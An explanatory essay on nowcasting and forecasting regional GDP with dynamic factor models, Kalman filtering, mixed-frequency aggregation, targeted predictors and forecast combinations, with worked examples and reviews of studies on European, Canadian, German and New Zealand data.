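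Spånberg (2022), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data*, shows that missing observations can be left out of the likelihood (the probability of the data under given parameters) if the noise is uncorrelated. The likelihood given the factors is then a product with one term per observation, and averaging over every value that a missing observation might have taken turns its term into 1. If the noise is in fact correlated, this method loses some information. For example, an unusually good figure for car orders might have helped to predict car output. The method also assumes that the timing of a release does not depend on the figure in it, which is reasonable for a statistical office with a fixed calendar.

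Mariano and Murasawa (2000), in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, get the same result in a different way, by entering an arbitrary number, such as zero, for a missing value and setting that series' loadings to zero for the period. The series' gain is then zero, so the arbitrary number has no effect, and the data table stays the same size.

The filter uses only data up to period $t$. For a backcast, later data matter as well, and a second pass called the Kalman smoother works backwards through the sample to include them:

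$$F_{t|T} = F_{t|t} + P_{t|t}A'P_{t+1|t}^{-1}\left(F_{t+1|T} - F_{t+1|t}\right)$$

In the example, suppose next quarter's factor is 1 point higher than the filter predicted. The smoother then raises this quarter's estimate by 0.20 points if all three indicators were available, but by 0.35 points if only the survey was. Estimates for quarters with little data depend more on neighbouring quarters. The final period has no later data, so the filter and the smoother give the same nowcast.

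### Three ways to estimate the parameters

In the example, the loadings, persistence and variances were known. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them without observing the factors.

In *A two-step estimator for large approximate dynamic factor models*, Reichlin, Doz and Giannone (2011) estimate the factors twice. The first step extracts them by principal components and regresses them on their own past by ordinary least squares, which gives all the parameters. The second step puts these parameters into the Kalman smoother and estimates the factors again. They prove that the estimated factors approach the true ones in large data sets. The method is fast, but the first step needs a complete table. Mosley and colleagues' software makes one by drawing smooth curves through gaps in the middle of a series and filling gaps at the ends with smoothed values of the series' median. This may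 be harmless when a long monthly series is missing two months, but for annual output in a quarterly table it would mean inventing three out of every four values.

In *A Quasi–Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large, Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Doz, Giannone and Reichlin (2012) study a second method, which looks for the parameters that make the data most likely. A standard way to find them is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It runs the smoother with the current parameters to estimate the factors and their uncertainty, re-estimates the parameters from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops improving. Principal components usually supply the starting values.

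The method is called "quasi" maximum likelihood because the likelihood treats the noise as uncorrelated across series and over time, even though it probably isn't. The estimated factors still approach the true ones in large data sets. Barigozzi and Luciani (2019), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, later proved that the EM estimates converge as fast as principal components. They found that EM estimates the factors more precisely than principal components if the noise is uncorrelated across series and generally less precisely if it is correlated, although in simulations the loss became negligible in large data sets. The algorithm can also stop at a local maximum, where small changes in the parameters worsen the fit but a distant set of parameters would improve it.

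The important extension for regional work is in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets with Arbitrary Pattern of Missing Data* (Banbura and Modugno, 2014), which adapts the estimation algorithm to accept series with different delays, frequencies and starting dates. Annual output can therefore go straight into a quarterly model.

It can't make up for the observations that annual data lack, though. With one factor, the updated loading of series $i$ is

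$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\sum_t a_{it}\,E(F_t)\,x_{it}}{\sum_t a_{it}\,E(F_t^2) + \sigma_i^2/v_i}$$

where $a_{it}$ is 1 if series $i$ has a value in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, $E$ denotes the smoother's estimates, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance. Leave out the last term in the denominator for now, as maximum likelihood does. Both sums then cover only the periods with data. A region with 20 annual figures gets a loading based on 20 observations, however many quarters and other series the model contains. Suppose the factor has a variance of 1, the noise 0.4 and the true loading is 0.77. Even a forecaster who knew the factor exactly would then have a standard error of 0.14 on the loading, twice as large as with 80 quarterly observations.

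The last term, $\sigma_i^2/v_i$, comes from the Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each parameter before looking at the data. A shrinkage prior centres the coefficients on a simple value, usually zero, with variance $v_i$. The smaller this variance, the more the estimate shrinks towards zero. For example, if the noise variance is 0.4, the prior variance is 0.1 and the least-squares estimate of a loading is 0.9, then with 20 observations the estimate becomes 0.9 × 20/24 = 0.75. With 80 observations it is 0.86, because the data have more weight relative to the prior.

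Shrinkage biases the estimates but makes them less sensitive to chance patterns, which is often worthwhile in a short sample. Spånberg shrinks coefficients on distant lags more than those on recent ones, as in the Minnesota prior. In his simulations, the resulting estimates were at least comparable to those from maximum likelihood, and generally better.

Spånberg's method returns a single most probable value for each parameter. Many Bayesian studies instead simulate the whole distribution with Gibbs sampling. For their Ecuadorian index, Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues draw a random path for the factor given the current parameters, then the loadings given that path, then the persistence coefficients and the variances of the shocks. They repeat this cycle 7,500 times and discard the first 2,500 rounds. The spread of the remaining draws includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as the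 factor. The two-step method and EM normally produce forecasts as if the estimated parameters were correct, so with 20 observations per region their forecast distributions will tend to be too narrow.

### How annual growth depends on quarterly growth

A quarterly model can use an annual figure only if it contains an equation that links the figure to quarterly values. Mariano and Murasawa derived the standard equation for quarterly GDP in a monthly model, and the same steps work for annual output in a quarterly model.

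Let $Q_t$ be output in quarter $t$ and $Y_t$ the total for the four quarters ending in $t$. The total is four times the arithmetic mean of the quarters. Replace that with the geometric mean, which is close to it when the quarters are of similar size:

$$\ln Y_t \approx \ln 4 + \tfrac14\left(\ln Q_t + \ln Q_{t-1} + \ln Q_{t-2} + \ln Q_{t-3}\right)$$

This makes the logarithm of the annual total a sum of quarterly logarithms, and the Kalman filter needs equations that are sums. Subtracting the same expression for the previous year gives annual growth:

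$$y_t = \ln Y_t - \ln Y_{t-4} \approx \tfrac14\sum_{j=0}^{3}\left(\ln Q_{t-j} - \ln Q_{t-j-4}\right)$$

Each bracket is growth over four quarters, which is the sum of four quarterly growth rates. With $g_t = \ln Q_t - \ln Q_{t-1}$, the four brackets are

$$\begin{aligned} & g_t + g_{t-1} + g_{t-2} + g_{t-3} \\ & g_{t-1} + g_{t-2} + g_{t-3} + g_{t-4} \\ & g_{t-2} + g_{t-3} + g_{t-4} + g_{t-5} \\ & g_{t-3} + g_{t-4} + g_{t-5} + g_{t-6} \end{aligned}$$

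The rate $g_t$ appears once, $g_{t-1}$ twice, $g_{t-2}$ three times and $g_{t-3}$ in all four rows, after which the count falls again. Dividing by four gives

$$y_t \approx \tfrac14 g_t + \tfrac24 g_{t-1} + \tfrac34 g_{t-2} + g_{t-3} + \tfrac34 g_{t-4} + \tfrac24 g_{t-5} + \tfrac14 g_{t-6}$$

When $t$ is the fourth quarter, $g_{t-3}$ is growth in the first quarter of the same year. It has the largest weight because it affects all four quarters. The last three terms belong to the previous year.

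Suppose output was 100 in every quarter, then fell by 4% in the second quarter of year 1 and stayed there.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | – |
| Year 1 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 388 | −3.0% |
| Year 2 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 384 | −1.0% |

For year 1, second-quarter growth is $g_{t-2}$, which has a weight of 3/4, so the 4% fall in output lowers annual growth by 3/4 × 4 = 3 percentage points. For year 2, that same quarter of year 1 is $g_{t-6}$, which has a weight of 1/4, so the fall lowers annual growth by 1 point. Growth in year 2 is therefore negative even though output did not change in any of that year's quarters.

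The approximation gets worse when quarters differ a lot. If output falls by 20% in the second quarter and recovers completely in the third, the annual total falls by 5.0%, but the geometric mean falls by 5.4%. For ordinary growth rates, the difference is tiny. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) describes the five-term version for months and quarters as the standard approximation in mixed-frequency models, with weights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

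The triangular pattern also depends on measuring quarterly growth from one quarter to the next. If a model instead uses growth over the same quarter a year earlier, annual growth is the average of the year's four rates. Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues use equal weights like these to link weeks to months and quarters.

In the Kalman filter, annual output is a quarterly series with a value in the fourth quarter and missing values in the other three. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement for monthly and annual mortality data. For output, the state has to contain seven quarters, from $t$ back to $t-6$, so that one annual figure can update them all.

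Suppose annual growth comes in 1 point above the prediction, the annual equation holds exactly, and the model was equally uncertain about each of the seven quarterly rates, with unrelated errors. The filter then raises its estimate of each rate in proportion to that rate's weight in the annual equation. The estimate for the first quarter rises by 0.36 points, those on either side of it by 0.27, the next ones by 0.18 and the outermost by 0.09. Once weighted, these revisions add up to 1 point of annual growth. But the annual figure contains no evidence that the first quarter was especially strong. The division comes entirely from the weights and the assumption of equal uncertainty, so any information about timing has to come from other series.

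Mariano and Murasawa combined US quarterly GDP with four monthly indicators (employment, income, industrial production and sales) for 1959 to 1998. The resulting index had a correlation of 0.98 with an index from a similar model without GDP, so the monthly series determined most of its path.

### The model for European regions

Barbaglia and colleagues have much less data. Their only regional data are annual gross value added (GVA) figures, and their quarterly data are national. They estimate a separate model for each country, so an Italian region's estimate uses only Italian data. The equations here come from the 2024 preprint, which covers 12 countries; the version published in 2026 covers 13.

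The first equation links a region's annual growth to unobserved quarterly factors, using the weights just derived. In the fourth quarter of each year,

$$y_{it} = \sum_{q}\lambda_{iq}\left(\tfrac14 f_{q,t} + \tfrac24 f_{q,t-1} + \tfrac34 f_{q,t-2} + f_{q,t-3} + \tfrac34 f_{q,t-4} + \tfrac24 f_{q,t-5} + \tfrac14 f_{q,t-6}\right) + \sum_{s}\kappa_{is}z_{s,t} + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is annual growth in region $i$, the $f$'s are the factors and the $z$'s are observed national series, with $\kappa_{is}$ their loadings. National GVA growth is always one of them. In the other quarters $y_{it}$ is missing. The triangular weights apply only to the unobserved factors. As Barbaglia and colleagues write the equation, a national series enters with its fourth-quarter value alone, so most of the national information about the rest of the year has to come in through the other two equations.

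The error $\epsilon_{it}$ lets the annual figure deviate from the estimated quarters. Barbaglia and colleagues need it because a few factors cannot reproduce every region's growth in every year. Many models do not allow this deviation. For example, *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data* (Chan, Poon and Zhu, 2023) estimates weekly US GDP and constrains the weekly estimates to match each published quarterly figure exactly.

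The second equation makes the regions add up to the nation. They adapt it from a model of the UK's regions by Gary Koop and colleagues:

$$z_{\text{GVA},t} = \sum_{q}\left(\sum_{i}\omega_i\lambda_{iq}\right)f_{q,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\omega_i$ is region $i$'s share of national GVA, so the right-hand side is the weighted average of the regions' quarterly growth plus an error. This equation holds every quarter because national growth is available every quarter.

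In a made-up country, two regions produce 60% and 40% of national output. If the model has one factor, with loadings of 1.2 for the larger region and 0.7 for the smaller one, the weighted average loading is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1. If national output falls by 2% in a quarter and the error is negligible, the factor must be −2. The model then estimates that output fell by 2.4% in the larger region and 1.4% in the smaller one, even though neither region's data for that quarter are available yet.

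A second factor with loadings of 0.4 and −0.6 would have a weighted average loading of 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. When this factor rises by 1, growth rises by 0.4 points in the larger region and falls by 0.6 points in the smaller one, so national growth stays the same. The constraint therefore contains no information about this factor. More generally, one national total per quarter can determine only one combination of the factors, so a model with five factors needs other information to estimate the rest.

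Part of the answer is the third equation, which describes how the factors and the national series develop together. With $g_t$ now standing for all of them in one vector,

$$g_t = A_1 g_{t-1} + A_2 g_{t-2} + \dots + A_P g_{t-P} + \eta_t, \qquad P \ge 7$$

This equation estimates the factors in quarters without regional data. It can also use past links between national growth and the other factors, if there are any. But with five unobserved factors, national GVA and seven lags, it has 6 × 6 × 7 = 252 coefficients. For Austria, the data available to estimate them are about 180 annual figures across all nine regions and roughly 80 quarters of national growth.

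So the estimates depend heavily on the priors. Barbaglia and colleagues use a horseshoe prior for the loadings and the lag coefficients. It puts most of its probability very close to zero but a fair amount far from it, which shrinks weak coefficients almost to zero and barely changes strong ones.

Their priors on the error variances also have a large effect. For the annual equation they use an inverse gamma prior with a shape parameter of 100. It has about the same weight as 200 observations, ten times as many as a region provides, and favours a very small error. For the national constraint the shape parameter is 5, equivalent to about ten observations, against some 80 quarters of data. They made this prior looser to allow for measurement errors and revisions.

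### What is regional about a quarterly regional estimate?

The equations imply a fairly clear division:

| Part of the estimate | Main source |
|---|---|
| Growth over a past year | The region's annual figure |
| How that growth divides into quarters | National quarterly growth, the factors' estimated dynamics and the priors |
| Differences between regions within a year | Loadings estimated from annual figures, on the assumption that they also apply to quarters |
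| Growth since the last annual figure | National growth and the factors' dynamics, multiplied by the region's loadings |

If a strike closes a small region's largest factory in the second quarter, but all the lost production is made up by December, the region's annual total is unchanged and national output hardly moves. The model's estimate for that quarter would be the same as if there had been no strike. The model also has no basis for giving two regions different quarterly paths if their annual growth is identical in every year, even if one relies on ski tourism and had a bad winter while the other relies on its port and had a bad summer.

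Barbaglia and colleagues estimate that quarterly growth was below −3% in Piedmont, Lombardy and Veneto in the first quarter of 2020, a larger drop than elsewhere in their sample, and connect it with the early outbreak of COVID-19 in northern Italy. That is plausible, and Italian national output did provide information about the timing. But the model has no quarterly data for either Lombardy or a southern region, so the estimated difference between them in that quarter comes from annual figures and loadings.

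The paper also states that the model detected the pandemic decline promptly. The maps supporting this use the full sample, including regional figures for 2020 and 2021 that came out much later. They are good evidence that the model can produce a sensible quarterly history in retrospect, but not that it would have shown the same regional differences in the summer of 2020.

The number of factors also affects the estimates. The paper's Austrian estimates use either one factor or five. With one factor, all nine regional series are scaled copies of a single curve, and many annual figures lie far from it. With five, the regions can move differently and the annual fit is much better, but the uncertainty bands are wider. The one-factor bands are narrow because they leave out the error $\epsilon_{it}$, which is large in the one-factor model, so they are a poor guide to how close the estimates are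 to actual output.

Nobody can check the quarterly estimates directly because these regions have no official quarterly figures, so Barbaglia and colleagues score their nowcasts against annual growth. A model could do well on that test, as theirs mostly does, and still place a downturn in the wrong quarter.

Indicators for the regions themselves would help more than a better filter. The US states have them. Creal, Medeiros and Sarlo (2026), in *Conditionally linear, matrix normal state space models*, arrange data for the 50 states in a table each period, with a row for each economic series and a column for each state, and model the whole table as

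$$Y_t = \Lambda F_t W' + E_t$$

The loadings in $\Lambda$ describe how the economic series respond to the factors, and those in $W$ describe how the states respond. With ten series, 50 states and a 2-by-3 table of factors, the model has 10 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 170 loadings. Giving each of the 500 state series its own loading on each of the six factors would require 500 × 6 = 3,000. The model can include series that states report during the year, such as employment, so a bad quarter in one state can affect that state's estimate even if the national figure barely changes.

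## Should the factors come from regional, national or international data?

National and foreign series are plentiful, timely and often go back decades, but they can miss local events like the factory strike in the previous section. Regional series pick up such events and proved valuable for Saxony and Baden-Württemberg, but there are few of them, and many are short or published late. Only 38 of the 285 predictors that Lehmann and Wohlrabe had for Saxony described Saxony itself.

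How much the choice matters depends on how closely the region follows the country. Suppose national developments account for 60% of the variance of a region's growth and local ones for the rest. National data then leave at least 40% of the variance unexplained, however many series they include. Suppose there are also regional indicators that track the region's growth directly, each with independent noise that has twice the variance of growth. A forecast from the average of two such indicators leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, compared with 40% for three indicators and 20% for eight.

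So a few rather poor regional indicators can forecast regional GDP as well as any amount of national data, if they are published in time. If they come out two quarters late, they lose much of that advantage.

Pooling regional, national and international data into one data set and extracting the factors by principal components often works less well than one would hope.

### Why more series can make a factor worse

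Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, explain the problem with a model that has one factor and equal loadings. If every loading is 1, the estimated factor is the average of the series, so its error is the average of their noise. With $N_1$ series whose noise has variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $N_2$ series whose noise has variance $\sigma_2^2$, all of it uncorrelated, the variance of that error is

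$$\frac{N_1\sigma_1^2 + N_2\sigma_2^2}{(N_1+N_2)^2}$$

Here is what happens to ten good series when a forecaster adds ten more:

| Data set | Error variance of the factor |
|---|---|
| 10 series with a noise variance of 1 | 0.100 |
| The same, plus 10 equally good series | 0.050 |
| The same, plus 10 series with a noise variance of 4 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus 10 copies of one of the original series | 0.325 |

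Noisy series do some damage, but near-duplicates do far more because their noise does not average out. (The formula does not cover the last row, where the noise is correlated.) Near-duplicates can enter a dataset unintentionally because statistical offices publish many overlapping series on the same industry. Of the 147 monthly US series that Boivin and Ng studied, 115 had noise with a correlation above 0.5 with the noise in some other series. For two of the stock market series, the correlation was 0.99.

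Extra series can also push a useful factor down the ranking, as the interest rates did to the orders in the earlier example. In one of Boivin and Ng's simulations, 20 series depended on one factor and 20 on another, and the target depended only on the second. They measured how far each forecast was from the ideal one, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always forecasting the average. Using one factor from the 20 relevant series gave a score of 0.28. Using one factor from all 40 gave 1.07, slightly worse than always forecasting the average. Using two factors from all 40 brought the score back down to 0.30, and adding 40 series of pure noise did not change it.

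If the simulation is any guide, irrelevant series are fairly harmless in regional work as long as the forecaster keeps enough factors, but a regional factor tends to rank low among them. If 38 of 285 series are regional, what they share with each other but not with the nation may only show up in the fourth or fifth component. With 28 quarters of data, few forecasters can include that many.

### Targeted predictors

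Principal components ignore the variable to be forecast. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, proposed choosing the predictors for their relation to that variable first and extracting factors only from those. The simpler version, hard thresholding, works like this:

1. For each predictor $x_i$, regress growth $h$ periods ahead on a constant, four lags of growth and that predictor alone:

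$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \gamma_1y_t + \dots + \gamma_4y_{t-3} + \beta_ix_{it} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

2. Compute the t-statistic of $\beta_i$, which is the estimate divided by its standard error.
3. Keep the predictors whose t-statistic exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Bai and Ng tried 1.28, 1.65 and 2.58.
4. Extract principal components from the predictors that remain, and use them in the usual forecasting regression.
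5. Repeat all of this for every horizon and every forecast date.

The lags of growth are there so that a predictor counts only if it adds something to an autoregression.

Hard thresholding examines one predictor at a time, so it can easily keep twenty versions of the same series. Soft thresholding considers them jointly, in a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The LASSO, the best-known method of this kind, minimizes

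$$\text{RSS} + \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, each least-squares coefficient moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops there if it reaches it. With $\lambda = 0.4$, coefficients of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, −0.1 and 0, and the third predictor drops out.

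The LASSO has two weaknesses that matter for regions. It cannot select more predictors than there are periods, and it tends to pick one predictor somewhat arbitrarily from a group of similar ones. Bai and Ng therefore use the elastic net, which adds a second penalty, $\lambda_2\sum_i\beta_i^2$, and tends to give similar predictors similar coefficients. The least angle regression algorithm ranks the predictors by the order in which they enter the equation. Bai and Ng extract factors from the first 30 and discard the estimated coefficients.

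Bai and Ng tested this on 132 monthly US series, mainly forecasting inflation but also four measures of economic activity. The table shows results for forecasts 12 months ahead, covering 1970 to 2003. Bai and Ng report ratios of mean squared errors to those of an autoregression, and the table gives the square roots of those ratios.

| Target | Factors from all 132 series | Hard thresholding (1.65) | Soft thresholding (30 series) |
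|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Employment | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Personal income | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Retail sales | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The gains were modest and unstable. In the 1990s, the relative RMSFE for industrial production was 1.03 with all the series and 1.19 with the best 30.

Boivin and Ng's results also call for some caution. They dropped series with highly correlated noise, without using the target variable, and kept 33 of their 147. The average ratio of mean squared errors for four measures of activity fell from 0.76 to 0.72. But they had measured those correlations over the whole sample, including years that a forecaster at the time would not have seen. When they used only past data, the ratio was 0.75, so forecasts from about a quarter of the series were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from all of them.

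Selecting predictors is much harder with only 28 quarters of data. Even if none of Saxony's 285 predictors had any value, around 30 would pass a t-statistic threshold of 1.65 by chance. A useful predictor with a correlation of 0.3 with future growth, after allowing for the lags, would typically have a t-statistic of about 1.5 and fail. With 120 months of data, the length of Bai and Ng's first sample, its t-statistic would be about 3.4.

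Kelly and Pruitt (2011), in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, avoid having to choose which predictors to keep or drop. In the simplest version, they regress each predictor on the target to measure how closely they are related, use those estimates to extract a factor in each period, and then regress the target on that factor. Their forecasts approach the best possible ones as the numbers of predictors and periods both grow, but this again doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts from a short regional series.

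### Canadian provinces, Germany and New Zealand

Kopoin, Moran and Paré (2013), in *Forecasting regional GDP with factor models*, used targeted predictors to forecast the real GDP of Canadian provinces. They compared provincial data alone with larger sets that added national and international series. The larger sets gave more accurate forecasts at horizons below one year, but provincial data alone did best at longer horizons.

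Kopoin and colleagues conclude that national and international shocks reach the provinces and show up in provincial series fairly quickly. Suppose US demand falls and provincial output follows over the next three quarters. US orders fall at once, while provincial employment may take a while to react, so the US series help with forecasts for those three quarters. By the sixth quarter, the effect on growth is over, and the US series add little to the forecast.

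Growth more than a year ahead is hard to forecast with any data, so the smaller set may also do best simply because it offers fewer chances to fit noise. Its forecasts can be more accurate than those from the larger sets without being very accurate.

For Germany as a whole, *Factor forecasting using international targeted predictors* (Schumacher, 2009) compares 124 German series with a set of 531 that adds series from 11 other countries. It forecasts GDP growth one to four quarters ahead for 1997 to 2004, and reports the ratio of the errors to those of a forecast equal to average past growth. When the factors came from all the series and a standard rule set the number of factors, adding foreign data made the forecasts worse at every horizon. At three quarters, the ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.17. When the elastic net was used to select 90 predictors, the ratio at that horizon was 1.08 for German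 data and 0.87 for the larger set.

That 0.87 is one of the best results among many settings, so the averages over all settings are a safer guide:

| Data | Selection | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| German and foreign | None | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| German | Elastic net | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
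| German and foreign | Elastic net | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

Each row shows the score for the average forecast of many models. Foreign data improved the forecasts at every horizon after preselection, though at four quarters no forecast beat average growth. At one quarter, the shortest horizon, foreign data also helped a little without preselection, so Schumacher's conclusion that they need it is less clear there.

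The results for New Zealand look different. In *Forecasting national activity using lots of international predictors*, Eickmeier and Ng (2009) used 446 national series and 434 from 12 trading partners, covering 1990 to 2007, to forecast GDP growth one quarter to two years ahead. Foreign data could improve the forecasts, but the largest gains came at the longer horizons.

The method mattered a great deal. Principal components did poorly on the foreign data, whose series had relatively little in common. The first foreign component had a correlation of only 0.3 with New Zealand's growth in the next quarter, compared with 0.5 for the first national component. Two other methods did better: ridge regression, which keeps every predictor but shrinks all the coefficients, and partial least squares, which builds factors from each predictor's covariance with the target.

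The long-horizon result also has the least data behind it. Eickmeier and Ng scored forecasts from 2000 onwards, and those eight years contain only four separate two-year periods. They also chose the number of lags that gave the smallest errors over the test period, which no forecaster could have done at the time.

### Regional answers and a national total

Regional data can also inform forecasts of national GDP. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, regularly interviews firms and other organizations in seven regions about output, employment, investment and prices. Martinsen, Ravazzolo and Wulfsberg (2011), in *Forecasting macroeconomic variables using disaggregate survey data*, extracted factors from each region's answers and used them to forecast growth in mainland Norway's GDP.

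Every region's factors beat an autoregression more often than not. Across 20 combinations of model, data treatment and horizon, the median relative RMSFE ranged from 0.78 for the East to 0.95 for Inland. A single set of factors from all the answers, used in the simpler of the two models, had a relative RMSFE of 0.71 one quarter ahead and 1.07 four quarters ahead.

Little can be concluded from the ranking of regions, because the test period was so short that Martinsen and colleagues did not attempt significance tests, and because the seven regional factors followed much the same path. That similarity is why one region's answers can forecast the national total. It also means that a regional survey may mostly measure the national cycle. If so, it adds little to national data, even for forecasting that region.

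Another way to use regional data is to add up regional forecasts into a national one. Demers and Dupuis (2005), in *Forecasting Canadian GDP*, found that this can improve forecasts for Canada.

### What could reconcile the results

The Canadian and German results are more consistent than they first appear. Kopoin and colleagues selected their predictors before extracting factors, and the same step made foreign data useful in Germany. In both countries, the wider data improved forecasts at horizons within a year. Principal components from unselected foreign data did badly in both Germany and New Zealand.

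New Zealand's long-horizon gains are harder to explain. Foreign shocks may reach New Zealand more slowly than they reach a Canadian province, or local data may already contain the short-run part of the foreign news. The second explanation has some support, since Eickmeier and Ng found that New Zealand's own business surveys captured much of the predictive information in the foreign series. The gains could also be due to chance, since they rest on only four separate two-year periods.

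The strength of the links between economies should matter too. Eickmeier and Ng cite a study of central and eastern European countries that found euro-area data of limited value at a time when those economies were only weakly correlated with the euro area. By the same logic, national and foreign data should help more in an exporting region like North Rhine-Westphalia than in a region like Berlin.

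Separating these explanations would require forecasting the same regions over the same years with each data set, with and without selection, at every horizon from one quarter to two years. It would also help to include a model with one factor from the regional series and another from the national series. This keeps the larger data set from dominating the regional factor, adds only two coefficients, and shows whether the regional series add anything once the national factor is included.

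## Do factor forecasts beat simple benchmarks for the German states?

Factor models can beat an autoregression for the German states, but averaging the forecasts from many small regressions usually beats it by more. In the broadest test, Lehmann and Wohlrabe ran 72 factor models for each of Saxony, Baden-Württemberg and Eastern Germany, alongside thousands of competing models.

### 72 factor models against 4,790 others

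Lehmann and Wohlrabe forecast quarter-on-quarter real GDP growth one to four quarters ahead, using quarterly GDP estimates for 1996 to 2010. They estimated every model on 28 quarters at a time. The forecasts cover 2003 to 2010, so there are 32 per horizon. To forecast the first quarter of 2010, for example, a model could use GDP up to the third quarter of 2009 and business surveys up to December.

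For each region, the 4,862 models were:

- 4 benchmarks, including the autoregression
- 286 regressions on past growth and one indicator
- 4,484 regressions on past growth and two indicators, one of 38 regional series and one of 118 national ones
- 16 combinations, which average the forecasts of the one-indicator regressions in different ways
- 72 factor models

The factor models used one, two or three factors, estimated by principal components, the two-step method or quasi maximum likelihood. The factors came from either the regional indicators or the full data set, and from either monthly or quarterly data. The forecasting equation either included past growth or left it out. These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions.

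Some factor models had a relative RMSFE below 1. But when Lehmann and Wohlrabe listed the 20 most accurate models for each region and horizon, only one factor model appeared in any of the 12 lists. It ranked 14th for Saxony four quarters ahead, with a relative RMSFE of 0.909, which means a typical error of 0.93 percentage points compared with 1.02 for the benchmark. The model used one factor from the Saxon indicators and no past growth, which is about as simple as a factor model can be.

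The table compares the combination that did best in nearly every list with the model in 20th place. All figures are relative RMSFEs.

| Region | Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | Weighted combination | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.507 |
| | 20th place | 0.797 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| Baden-Württemberg | Weighted combination | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
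| | 20th place | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Eastern Germany | Weighted combination | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.654 |
| | 20th place | 0.942 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.992 |

(For Baden-Württemberg one quarter ahead, a combination of regional indicators alone did better still, at 0.589.)

A factor model missing from the top-20 list can have been no more accurate than the model in 20th place. For Eastern Germany four quarters ahead, this means that none of the 72 factor models reduced the autoregression's error by even 1%. For Saxony one quarter ahead, however, a factor model could have been almost 20% more accurate than the autoregression and still missed the list.

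The near absence of factor models from the lists is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. They were only 1.5% of the models, so random rankings would have given them three or four of the 240 places rather than one. There were 4,484 two-indicator regressions, and the best of so many models will look good partly by luck. The combinations are more impressive, since there were only 16 of them and they took at least two places in every list.

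The factor models also used older data than the one-indicator regressions. To avoid the ragged edge, Lehmann and Wohlrabe extracted factors only from data up to the previous quarter, while the regressions could use surveys from the current quarter. Surveys are among the best predictors in this data set. For example, the ifo Institute's business climate index for Baden-Württemberg had a relative RMSFE of 0.725 one quarter ahead on its own. The factor models may therefore have done worse partly because they lacked the latest quarter of survey data, which a Kalman filter could have let them use.

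### How the winning combination sets its weights

A forecast combination is a weighted average of the forecasts of $K$ models:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{pool}}_{t+h} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat y^{(k)}_{t+h}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The simplest choice is equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$. A trimmed average first drops the models with the worst records. The winning combination keeps every model but gives more weight to those with small past errors:

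$$w_k = \frac{1/\lambda_k}{\sum_j 1/\lambda_j}, \qquad \lambda_k = e_{k,1}^2 + \delta\,e_{k,2}^2 + \delta^2 e_{k,3}^2 + \dots$$

Here $e_{k,1}$ is model $k$'s latest known error, $e_{k,2}$ the one before it, and so on. The discount factor $\delta$ sets how fast old errors lose influence.

Suppose model A missed by 0.2 points last time and by 1.0 the time before, while model B missed by 0.6 and then 0.3. With $\delta = 1$, each model's two errors count equally, so $\lambda$ is 1.04 for A and 0.45 for B, and A gets 30% of the weight. With $\delta = 0.1$, the value Lehmann and Wohlrabe used, $\lambda$ is 0.14 for A and 0.37 for B, and A gets 72%.

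A discount factor of 0.1 is so low that the weights depend almost entirely on each model's latest error. A model that happened to be nearly right last time can therefore get most of the weight. If it missed by 0.01 points and another model missed by 0.5, it gets 2,500 times as much weight. These weights produced the best results in the study, even though one would expect them to be very noisy. Lehmann and Wohlrabe report that other discount factors performed similarly.

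### Did the weights use hindsight?

A forecaster can use only errors that are known when the forecast is made. Lehmann and Wohlrabe don't make clear whether their weights meet this condition. The exponent on $\delta$ in their formula suggests that the sum should stop at the latest known error, but they write it as running to $N$, which elsewhere in the paper covers all 32 forecasts. Taken literally, the formula would include future errors and give $\delta$ a negative exponent for them, so an error five quarters after the latest known one would count 100,000 times as much as that one.

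Nobody would intend that, so the upper limit is probably a notation error. But the text doesn't state that the weights use only past errors, or explain how they were set for the first forecasts in 2003, when there were no past errors. Similarly, it says that trimming drops the "worst" performers but doesn't give the period over which they are ranked. *Economic Growth and Business Cycle Forecasting at the Regional Level* (Lehmann, 2016) repeats both the formula and the description of trimming.

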